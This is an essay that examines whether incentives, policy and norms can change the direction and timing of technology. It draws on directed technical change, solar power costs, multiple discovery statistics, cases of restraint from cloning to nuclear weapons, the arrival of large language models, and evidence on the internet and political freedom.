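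### How rewards steer research

Economists call their version of this argument *directed technical change*. Daron Acemoglu of MIT developed the modern theory, building on a suggestion that John Hicks made in 1932. Inventors work where they expect to earn the most, and their earnings depend on the price an invention commands and the number of units it applies to. For two fields, A and B,

reward for A / reward for B = (price in A / price in B) × (market size in A / market size in B).

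Suppose an engineer can improve either batteries or petrol engines, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. Carmakers will pay $100 per car for either improvement, and people buy one million electric cars and four million petrol cars a year.

| | Price ratio | Market ratio | Battery reward | Engine reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 | 1/4 | $100 million | $400 million |
| A fuel tax moves a million buyers to electric cars | 1 | 2/3 | $200 million | $300 million |
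| The same tax, plus a subsidy that raises the battery payment to $150 | 1.5 | 2/3 | $300 million | $300 million |

The engineer starts with a strong reason to work on engines and ends up with no reason to prefer them, even though nobody has ordered her to do anything.

The two ratios can also pull in opposite directions, because a product usually becomes cheaper as it becomes more plentiful. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how readily buyers switch between A and B when their relative price changes. If M is the size of A's market relative to B's, the relative price is M^(−1/σ), and the relative reward becomes

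M × M^(−1/σ) = M^(1 − 1/σ).

Doubling M raises the relative reward by 59 percent when σ is 3, so that buyers switch easily, but halves it when σ is one half. With close substitutes, research goes to the larger market, improves the products already sold there and makes that market even larger. An early lead can last for decades, and a temporary policy may have permanent effects if it pushes the other technology far enough ahead.

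### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on 3,412 firms and individual patent holders in the car industry between 1986 and 2005. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they used only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

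Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, because oil prices change for all firms at once and a comparison over time could confuse their effect with that of other changes. If a firm had filed two-thirds of its patents in the United States and one-third in Germany before 1986, they weighted the two countries' later fuel prices roughly in that proportion, with an adjustment for the size of each economy. Fuel taxes differ widely between countries, so firms with different markets faced different price changes in the same year.

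A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. At the average rates in the sample, this was roughly 27 more clean patents a year and 44 fewer dirty ones, so higher prices redirected research without increasing the total. Aghion and colleagues also found the persistence that the theory predicts. Firms with many dirty patents tended to keep producing them, and firms did more clean research if their inventors worked in countries where others were doing it.

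Government research subsidies and emission rules had no statistically significant effect, and the result for subsidies surprised Aghion and colleagues. Patents are only a rough measure of progress, since most never lead to a successful product. Still, the study is better evidence than a single case history because it compares thousands of decisions made under different prices.

Markets can redirect research without any political decision, but car buyers, like buyers of AI, have little reason to consider the harm to strangers. Aghion and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that an economy left to itself will therefore do too much research on polluting technologies, and that past research of this kind makes the problem worse. Medicine has a similar bias, because drug companies have much more reason to study the illnesses of people who can pay than to study malaria. People can therefore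 choose technology's direction without the public having a say or anyone considering those who bear the harm.

### How solar power became cheap

Solar power shows what sustained political choice can do. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for years almost no one but satellite builders could afford them. After the 1973 oil crisis, the American government funded research and bought panels. Japan subsidised panels for household roofs from 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for twenty years to anyone who fed solar power into the grid, and Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to supply this market.

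Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and about 30 cents by 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Their price has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time cumulative world production has doubled. At that rate, a 99 percent fall takes about 21 doublings, or a two-million-fold increase in production. Someone had to buy those panels while they were still poor value. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik calculated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012.

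The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90 percent less than in 2010. That was 41 percent below the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative, though the comparison leaves out much of the cost of supplying power after dark. Solar panels produced about 7 percent of the world's electricity that year.

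### Who gets the gains

People can also contest how a technology's benefits are divided. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue against the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They distinguish *average* productivity, or output per worker, from *marginal* productivity, which is what one more worker would add. If a machine lets two people do the work of ten, output per worker rises fivefold, but the owner may have no use for a third person and no reason to raise the two workers' pay.

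In their account, workers share the gains under two conditions. The technology has to create new tasks for people as well as remove old ones, and workers need enough *countervailing power*, through unions, votes or laws, to claim a share. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, shows why the second condition matters. It made American cotton highly profitable and increased the demand for labour in the South. In a free labour market, that should have raised wages. Under slavery, the workers gained nothing, and the demand instead raised the price that owners paid for them.

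Acemoglu and Johnson's main example is more contested. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages rose by only 12 percent, according to figures the economic historian Robert Allen assembled in 2009. From 1840 to 1900, wages rose faster than output. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change partly to railways and other industries that created new kinds of work, and partly to unions, factory laws and wider voting rights.

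Allen's explanation does not depend on power. New machinery made capital scarce and profits high, and wages caught up once owners had saved and invested enough. The timing also counts against a purely political account, because wages were rising by the 1850s, but most working men in towns got the vote only in 1867 and those in the countryside in 1884. Other historians dispute the wage figures. Gregory Clark's series for building workers shows earlier and larger gains.

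In a 2024 article, Acemoglu and Johnson defended their view with the history of cotton. Spinning machines produced cheap yarn and at first created plenty of work for hand-weavers. Power looms then replaced the weavers, whose real wages failed to rise for decades although cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. This is good evidence that productivity can grow without benefiting workers, but it supports the condition about new tasks better than the one about political power. It also shows why steering technology towards helping workers is difficult, since few people watching the first spinning machines could have known that they would enrich the hand-weavers, or for how long.

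### The reply about substitutes

Barnett and colleagues can accept most of these cases as choices between close substitutes. Such choices affect the details and timing of technology but not its general course. Record-playback and numerical control both cut metal, and petrol and electric cars both carry people to work.

Drago's example of renewable energy is a partial answer to Barnett and colleagues, who treat the existence of a substitute for a technology as a given. In 1975 solar power cost hundreds of times too much to be a practical substitute for coal, and governments spent decades turning it into one. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on earlier political choices.

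But renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, not close to half, as Drago says. Much of that third came from hydroelectric dams, and fossil fuels still supplied nearly 60 percent. No large country gave up a decisive advantage to support solar power, either. Germany's surcharge for renewable energy cost its electricity customers around €25 billion a year at its height, less than 1 percent of national output, which a rich country can afford without falling behind its rivals. Solar cells would probably have become cheap eventually without these policies, because satellites, remote telephones and pocket calculators gave manufacturers some reason to improve them.

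The policies may therefore have mainly changed the date, perhaps by decades. That matters a great deal for climate change, because carbon dioxide from coal burned in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

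## Would the same technologies arrive whatever people decided?

If most technologies are like solar power, people can change when technologies arrive but not which ones do. One test is how often inventors independently make the same invention, since such an invention did not depend on any one of them. Another is what happened when governments or scientists tried to refuse a technology.

### Multiple discovery

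*Multiple discovery* occurs when two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery at about the same time. The telephone is the standard example. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing almost the same design. Barnett and colleagues report that Bell's was the fifth filing that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. They also cite the method still used to produce the world's aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found in 1886. Each dissolved aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passed an electric current through it. In March 1937 Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain a month later.

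In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* reports their conclusion that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, although nobody can know them in advance. Kevin Kelly (2010) says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. Because such a search leaves out inventions made by only one person, it can't show how common duplicates are. The list was also generous in what it counted. It names five men as possible inventors of the steamboat, including the Marquis de Jouffroy, whose boat ran in 1783, and Robert Fulton, who started a service on the Hudson in 1807 and knew about several earlier steamboats.

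The sociologist Robert Merton collected 261 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once are what needs explaining. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, who died in 1810 leaving many unpublished discoveries that other people made again without knowing of his work. Cavendish had found what is now called Ohm's law by about 1781, more than forty years before Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

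Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about the word "inevitable", which he thought applied only under conditions that nobody had yet identified well. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. He warned that if a funding body paid only one team to work on each problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

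### What chance alone predicts

The psychologist Dean Simonton showed that a simple chance process could produce many multiples. Suppose that many people are each trying to make various inventions, and that each attempt has only a small chance of success. Let μ (mu) be the average number of independent successes per possible invention over some period. The share of inventions that people make exactly *k* times then follows a Poisson distribution:

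P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

| Average successes (μ) | Missed in the period | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

A mean of one discoverer per possible invention fits Merton's collection fairly well. It predicts that of 261 multiples, about 182 would have two discoverers, 61 three and 15 four. The actual numbers were 179, 51 and 17. But with that mean, inventors would also miss more than a third of possible inventions. A historian would see only the inventions that somebody made, and 42 percent of those would be multiples. Multiples can therefore be common even if many possible inventions are never made.

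The multiples alone are not enough to calculate how many inventions nobody made. Simonton later simulated six versions of the process, some of which let inventors hear about one another's successes or failures. All six produced the same pattern of doubles and triples, but different numbers of inventions that nobody made.

An invention that people miss in one period can still be made in the next. If each possible invention is made an average of once per decade, 37 percent are still missing after ten years, but fewer than 1 percent are missing after fifty. If a government halves the number of people who try, the average falls to 0.5 and the share missing after a decade rises to 61 percent. In this model, people can therefore have a good deal of influence over when inventions arrive, but almost all of them arrive eventually as long as people keep trying.

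### How often people duplicate one another's work

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that start from all the ideas in a field instead of a list of famous duplicates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5 percent of projects would be beaten to their result before they finished. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before they publish, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. Two teams had done so for 2.9 percent of proteins. For American patents, formal disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02 percent.

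Clancy then asks how long the world would wait for an idea if somebody abandoned it. If the chance that another person publishes it is 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 0.97^20, or 54 percent. At 10 percent a year, it is 12 percent. The 10 percent rate may be closer to the truth for important ideas, because they attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of scientific and technical knowledge is fairly secure, but its branches could easily have been different. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

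In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 major inventions from between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them (55 percent), more than one person had described a workable idea or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38 percent), more than one person had succeeded or come close. The smaller figure is the better measure of multiple invention because the larger one includes cases like the transistor, which Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built with the materials of his time.

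Potter also had to judge whether inventors had worked independently. He points out that Thomas Hancock developed his process for hardening rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Automated searches have a similar problem. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classified 64 of 80 papers as simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of these were single findings that the same authors had reported in several publications.

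Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count of 38 percent does not support "almost all", but it is much higher than Clancy's figures and close to the 42 percent that Simonton's model gives for a mean of 1. Lemley adds that inventions made by only one person often came from laboratory accidents. Accidents are unpredictable, so the timing of these inventions probably varies more.

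In a later essay, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became possible. More than half appeared within ten years of the date when Claude estimated they would have been straightforward to make. For inventions after 1900, the figure was 75 percent. Thirty inventions took more than a century, and 29 of those dated from before 1900. Potter admits that these are an AI's guesses. Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, points out that an invention needs a market as well as the technical means, which helps explain some of the long waits. For example, a safety brake for lifts was not worth much until buildings had powered lifts.

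If technology could follow only one path, scientists who cannot talk to one another should keep finding the same things. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and according to a study Clancy describes, the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subfields that Americans hardly touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before he asked a Soviet colleague, whose compatriots had worked extensively on such questions. But mathematicians have more freedom than weapons designers to follow their own interests, and both superpowers built hydrogen bombs within a few years of each other.

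More fundamentally, multiple discovery shows only that individual inventors are replaceable. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, worked under the same patent law and were both trying to improve the telegraph. If either man had died in 1875, Americans would still have had the telephone. They might not have had it if the government had banned electrical speech, or if no investor had wanted it. To learn whether laws and shared norms can change what gets built, one has to look at cases where people tried to use them.

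### Cloning and gene editing

Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a human being, and many countries have since banned human reproductive cloning. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample to their thesis but think it is weak evidence against it, because cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. A country that cloned its best physicists, for example, would have to wait for the clones to grow up.

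They also say that cloning humans has been feasible for about one generation, which probably overstates how much restraint people have shown. Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method in the late 2010s, and they had to implant 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. A human attempt with those odds would have horrified even people who don't object to cloning. Cloning therefore shows that people can refuse a dangerous and not very useful technology, which few determinists deny.

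Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants inherit, is a better test because the technique is much easier. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third edited child was born in 2019, and no one has confirmed any since.

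Many laboratories could have repeated the work, but norms seem to have stopped them as much as law enforcement did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for an AI treaty, argues that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", so placing work outside accepted norms can do a lot to discourage it. But this restraint may not last. In 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing as a way to prevent inherited disease.

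### Biological and nuclear weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a convention banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

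The convention had no inspectors, so it could not stop a state determined to cheat. Most other states still did not pursue biological weapons. One likely reason is that the weapons are slow and unpredictable, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons. Another is that the Soviet programme was secret, so rivals felt little pressure to match it. Some Western officials had suspicions about the programme but did not know its scale.

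Nuclear weapons are a much harder case for believers in political agency, because the first attempts to prevent them failed. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on fission secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949. One lesson researchers draw from this, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that a plan that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

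Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have gone far better. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all gave up weapons programmes, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can forgo such a weapon. This fits the countries that built one, but dozens of others could probably have built one too and have held back for sixty years.

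This restraint has several causes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, international inspectors check civilian nuclear plants. Making the explosive material takes large facilities or reactors, which are difficult to hide. And many of the countries that held back were American allies, who could rely on American bombs instead of building their own. This limits the lesson, because Germany or Japan might have decided differently if no friendly country had had the bomb.

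### Nuclear power and encryption

The physics of nuclear power is the same everywhere, but countries have made very different use of it. After the 1973 oil crisis, France built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. American utilities stopped ordering new plants in the late 1970s, partly because costs had risen and demand was growing more slowly than expected. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island then strengthened opposition. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Coal and gas were available as substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues say, but that does not explain why France and Germany chose differently.

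Encryption was much harder to control. American rules treated it as a munition until 1996, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but secrecy had failed by then. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people can communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept this secret until 1997, but American academics found the same methods and published them in 1976 and 1977. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. When prosecutors investigated him, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, since the export rules did not cover printed books.

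The controls did not keep strong encryption from anyone for long, but they made the internet less secure for about two decades. To comply, software companies sold foreign customers a deliberately weakened form of encryption. Many websites still accepted the weak versions in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently tried to prevent a technology before anyone could build it. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, and a *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not attack it. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for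 it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Several of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells.

They thought making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, so it is too soon to say whether the call has worked. It has some advantages over earlier efforts, because no company depends on mirror bacteria and chemists can make the most useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without a living cell.

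After biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, guidelines on combining DNA from different organisms prohibited the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly infectious germs. American officials relaxed many of the rules within a few years as the work came to look safer, and by 1982 a company was selling human insulin made in bacteria. The episode probably delayed the industry by a couple of years at most.

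### Comparing the cases

| Technology | Advantage to its owner | Substitutes | Who could make it | Can others check? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment | Some laboratories | Hard before birth | No known case since 1996 |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Embryo screening | Many laboratories | Hard before birth | No confirmed birth since 2019 |
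| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional arms | Dozens of states | Very hard | Decades for most, none for the USSR |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | A protector's weapons | Perhaps 40 states | Fairly easy | None for the first states, 60 years for most others |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, renewables | Dozens of states | Easy | Decades in some countries, little in France |
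| Strong encryption | Large | None | Anyone with a computer | Nearly impossible | A few years |
| Mirror bacteria | Small so far | Mirror molecules from chemists | Nobody yet | Hard | Too early to tell |

Almost every factor made encryption hard to control. It offered a large advantage and had no substitute, millions of people could copy it, and nobody could check whether they were complying with restrictions. Nuclear weapons offered an even larger advantage, yet most states do without them. Other states can detect a weapons programme, and relatively few countries have the means to start one. So the size of the advantage, which Barnett and colleagues stress, does not alone determine whether a technology can be controlled. However, these are only seven cases, and hindsight may have biased the estimates of advantage.

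### Abandoned technologies leave few records

Cases like these are also a poor sample, because a project that a cautious manager cancels after two meetings leaves at most a file, far less evidence than the products, patents and memoirs left by firms that succeed. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common technological restraint has been, partly because it is hard to see.

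AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to correct for this by searching for *resisted technological temptations*, which are technologies that people did not pursue despite strong incentives. In a 2022 essay on slowing AI, its co-founder Katja Grace listed candidates including geoengineering and new recreational drugs. Her most striking example is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. After several children in an early trial developed rheumatic fever, American regulators blocked such vaccines from the late 1970s until the mid-2000s. Other countries could have gone ahead, but none brought a vaccine to market. One regulator's decision seems to have delayed the vaccine worldwide, and the delay probably led to many deaths.

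The bias can also run the other way. Secret programmes make restraint look more successful than it is, as the Soviet one did for nearly twenty years. A researcher looking for technologies that people resisted may also include some that hardly anyone wanted. If a supersonic airliner would lose money on every flight, its absence needs no political explanation. A case should count as restraint only if there is evidence that somebody wanted the technology, could plausibly have built it, and stopped for some reason other than cost.

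### When would large language models have arrived?

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are the most important recent example for both sides. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Barnett and colleagues see this two-year gap as a sign that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites are in place.

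Drago replies that a few unusual decisions brought the world "decades closer" to general intelligence. Google published its design for the *transformer*, the type of neural network that these models use, although he thinks secrecy would have been more profitable. Donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He also points out that experts' forecasts of the time left until general intelligence arrives have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

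Shorter forecasts are weak evidence that people's decisions change when a technology arrives. The predicted wait can shorten because a decision brought the event forward or because the earlier forecast was wrong. Forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI, so probably much of the change came from correcting earlier errors.

There is also some evidence of multiple discovery. In 2018 the teaching group fast.ai, the Allen Institute for AI, OpenAI and Google each published models that first learned from large amounts of ordinary text and were then adapted to particular tasks. The work was not fully independent, since the later groups had read the earlier papers, but the two earliest models did not use transformers. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had chatbots. Google had announced one in 2021 but kept it from the public, and Anthropic had trained an early version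 of Claude but chosen not to release it. Without OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, the public would probably have had access to such a system within a year or two.

But the two-year gap doesn't reflect the decisions that made the computing power available. Nvidia's graphics chips were mostly for video games until the company spent years making them useful for other kinds of calculation. Someone also had to be willing to spend an unusually large sum on a single experimental training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

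A rough calculation shows how much that willingness may have mattered. If no company had been prepared to spend more than a sixteenth of what GPT-4 cost, roughly what outside analysts think GPT-3 cost, the price of training a model as good as GPT-4 would have had to halve four times before anyone built one. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, and that better methods halved the computing needed about every eight months.

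- With cheaper chips alone, four halvings take 4 × 2.5 = 10 years.
- With better methods improving at the same pace as well, there are 1/2.5 + 12/8 = 1.9 halvings a year, so four take about 2 years.

The true delay would probably be between two and ten years, because companies that spend less on AI also find fewer improvements to their methods. That is shorter than the decades Drago suggests, but long enough to undermine the claim that nobody's choices affected the date. The comparison also covers only how much a few firms chose to spend. Nobody tried to refuse large language models before they existed, so their history cannot show whether a refusal would have worked.

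### Telling a delay from a lasting change

The simplest evidence is how long people have held back from using a technology, but it is weaker than it looks. If the chance that someone breaks a taboo is *p* each year, the taboo survives *n* years with probability (1 − p)^n. About thirty years have passed since Dolly the sheep was cloned. At 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody would have cloned a human by now is only 4 percent, so the yearly chance has probably been lower. At 3 percent a year, the chance of no human clone by now is 40 percent, and at 1 percent it is 74 percent. Thirty years without a clone is therefore consistent with either rate, though a clone would probably appear within a few decades at 3 percent and might take a century at 1 percent. Cloning a person was not practical for much of that time, so the evidence is even weaker than these figures suggest.

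A better test is whether people build a technology once their reasons for holding back weaken. In 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radioactive material along its path, because ballistic missiles did the same job better and officials worried about where they could test it. For about fifty years the world seemed to have abandoned the idea. Then Russia, which wanted a weapon that could evade American missile defences, developed its own nuclear-powered cruise missile and announced it in 2018. The American cancellation had only delayed the technology.

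American nuclear power may be going the same way. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to power data centres, so that the reactor's owner could reopen it. The long halt in ordering reactors will look like a postponement if utilities now order them by the dozen. But if they buy solar panels and batteries instead, the halt may have lasted long enough for another technology to replace nuclear power, which would mean it changed technology's course.

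If most countries still refuse heritable gene editing once doctors can do it safely and cheaply, their refusal will owe more to values than to fear of harming embryos. Nuclear weapons would face a similar test if South Korea, Japan and Germany lost American protection. If all three built bombs within ten years, their restraint had depended on the alliance; otherwise, something more durable had been holding them back.

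## Has technology made people freer?

People have less reason to delay or redirect a technology if its normal development makes them freer. Many writers and politicians expected computer networks to make people freer, and researchers have since tested that prediction in several ways.

### The prediction

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool gave a careful version of the argument that technology makes people freer in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983). When few people had used a networked computer, he described a "network of networks" that would carry films, money, news and petitions. Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30* (2013) quotes his view that "electronic technology is conducive to freedom". He thought only "political errors" could leave people less free to use the networks than they had been to use the printing press.

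Pool was very worried about those errors. American law left print almost free of regulation but required broadcasters to have a licence, and he feared that once newspapers travelled over wires, officials would treat them like television. Robinson (1984), in *Book Review*, thought he exaggerated the danger, since American courts had strengthened protection of the press during the decades when television spread. But both men expected the law to settle the matter. In a passage that Brookings' *Technologies of Freedom, Revisited* reprints, Pool wrote that the loss of liberty was not inevitable "as long as the First Amendment stands" and courts take it seriously. He also wrote that people had struggled for five hundred years for the right to print freely, and had won it in only a few countries. Print, his model of a liberating technology, had therefore coexisted with censorship for centuries.

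John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, dropped Pool's condition. In February 1996 the United States passed a law that punished indecent language on the internet. Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told the world's governments that cyberspace was "naturally independent of the tyrannies you seek to impose on us" and called it "an act of nature". He predicted that the online border controls of China, Russia and other countries would soon fail. In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent speech under the First Amendment, so in this case Americans owed their freedom online to a court, as Pool would have expected.

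US President Bill Clinton made the best-known forecast about China when he wanted Congress to normalise trade with it. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) said that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem" and compared Chinese efforts to control the internet to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He admitted that trade did not guarantee political reform, but said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". He also said that as state firms closed, the government would have fewer ways to control people because it would no longer be everyone's employer and landlord.

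In the same year, Kurzweil called computing and communications "largely responsible" for the spread of democracy, but the dates fit his explanation badly. Portugal, Spain and Greece became democracies in the 1970s, much of Latin America in the 1980s and most of eastern Europe around 1990, when hardly any of their citizens had used the internet. Foreign broadcasts and photocopiers probably helped in some countries, but in Portugal army officers tired of fighting colonial wars overthrew the dictatorship.

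### Morozov's dissent

Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, worked from 2006 to 2008 on Western-funded projects to promote democracy online, then left because they sometimes seemed to hurt the people they were meant to help. In *Texting Toward Utopia*, he called faith in the internet's transformative power a form of technological determinism. He thought its adherents wrongly assumed that governments could only shut websites down. The Chinese authorities were already paying people to post favourable comments, and a private Russian company had successfully distributed a film online that blamed Georgia alone for the 2008 war.

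He also doubted that citizens would use the internet as Western reformers hoped. East Germans who could receive West German television opposed their government less than those who could not. Young Chinese people might prefer *The Sopranos* to a report from Amnesty International. Even people who learned about their rulers' crimes could have "lots of information and very little power to act on it".

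Morozov (2009), in *How dictators watch us on the web*, takes his most telling example from his own country, Belarus. After police crushed the protests that followed the 2006 election, young Belarusians used a blogging site to arrange small gatherings where they simply smiled or ate ice cream. Police arrested some of them, photographs spread abroad, and Western admirers celebrated a new kind of protest. The police then began reading the same blog. They sometimes arrived before the protesters did, and they used the protesters' own pictures to identify them. The security service interrogated many of them, and soon only the most committed still came.

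Morozov accepted that the internet made protest easier. According to the theory he opposed, people who dislike a regime stay at home until they see many others protesting safely, and the internet lets them see this much faster. But they can also see arrests online. In Belarus, he wrote, most people who were undecided about protesting became more reluctant to join.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

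Morozov and his opponents mostly argued from anecdotes. Economists later tested part of the question using the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. For *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times, and found that approval of the government had not been falling before 3G arrived. As a further check, they used lightning, which damages equipment and so delays new networks for reasons unrelated to politics.

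In the average region, 39 percent of people gained access over the decade. Confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and the share of people who thought the government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. Access had no such effect on trust in the local police, whom people can observe without a phone.

Results varied widely between countries. Approval did not fall where governments censored the internet, although 3G brought more people online there too. It fell most where the state controlled newspapers and television but not the internet. It rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland. After real corruption scandals, perceptions of corruption increased more in regions with 3G. These findings suggest that many people learned something true about their rulers. Guriev and colleagues could not test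 how much false stories also contributed.

They also studied 102 elections in 33 European democracies. Over the decade, the growth of 3G in an average region reduced the governing party's share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points, and raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and of left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing, and turnout fell by 2 points. Being able to punish a bad government makes voters freer. But some populist parties, such as Fidesz in Hungary, have weakened the courts and the press after winning power, so a technology that helps voters remove one government may help elect another that is harder to remove.

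### Inside China's firewall

Clinton's forecast depended on people wanting the information their government was hiding. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this on 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to software for reaching blocked websites, and encouraged some of these students, for four months, to visit Western news sites.

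Access alone had little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites. The students who also received encouragement kept reading foreign news after it ended, and about 23 percent of those newly exposed to it eventually paid to keep their access. The encouraged students knew more about events the government had censored, expected slower economic growth and trusted the government less. In Chen and Yang's ranking of all the students by knowledge and attitudes, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. Students given both were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

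The firewall is easy to get around. Morozov wrote in 2009 that even a half-determined activist could find a way. But only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly bought software to get through. The experiment suggests that few people have even that much determination, so the government can leave gaps in the wall for businesses that need them.

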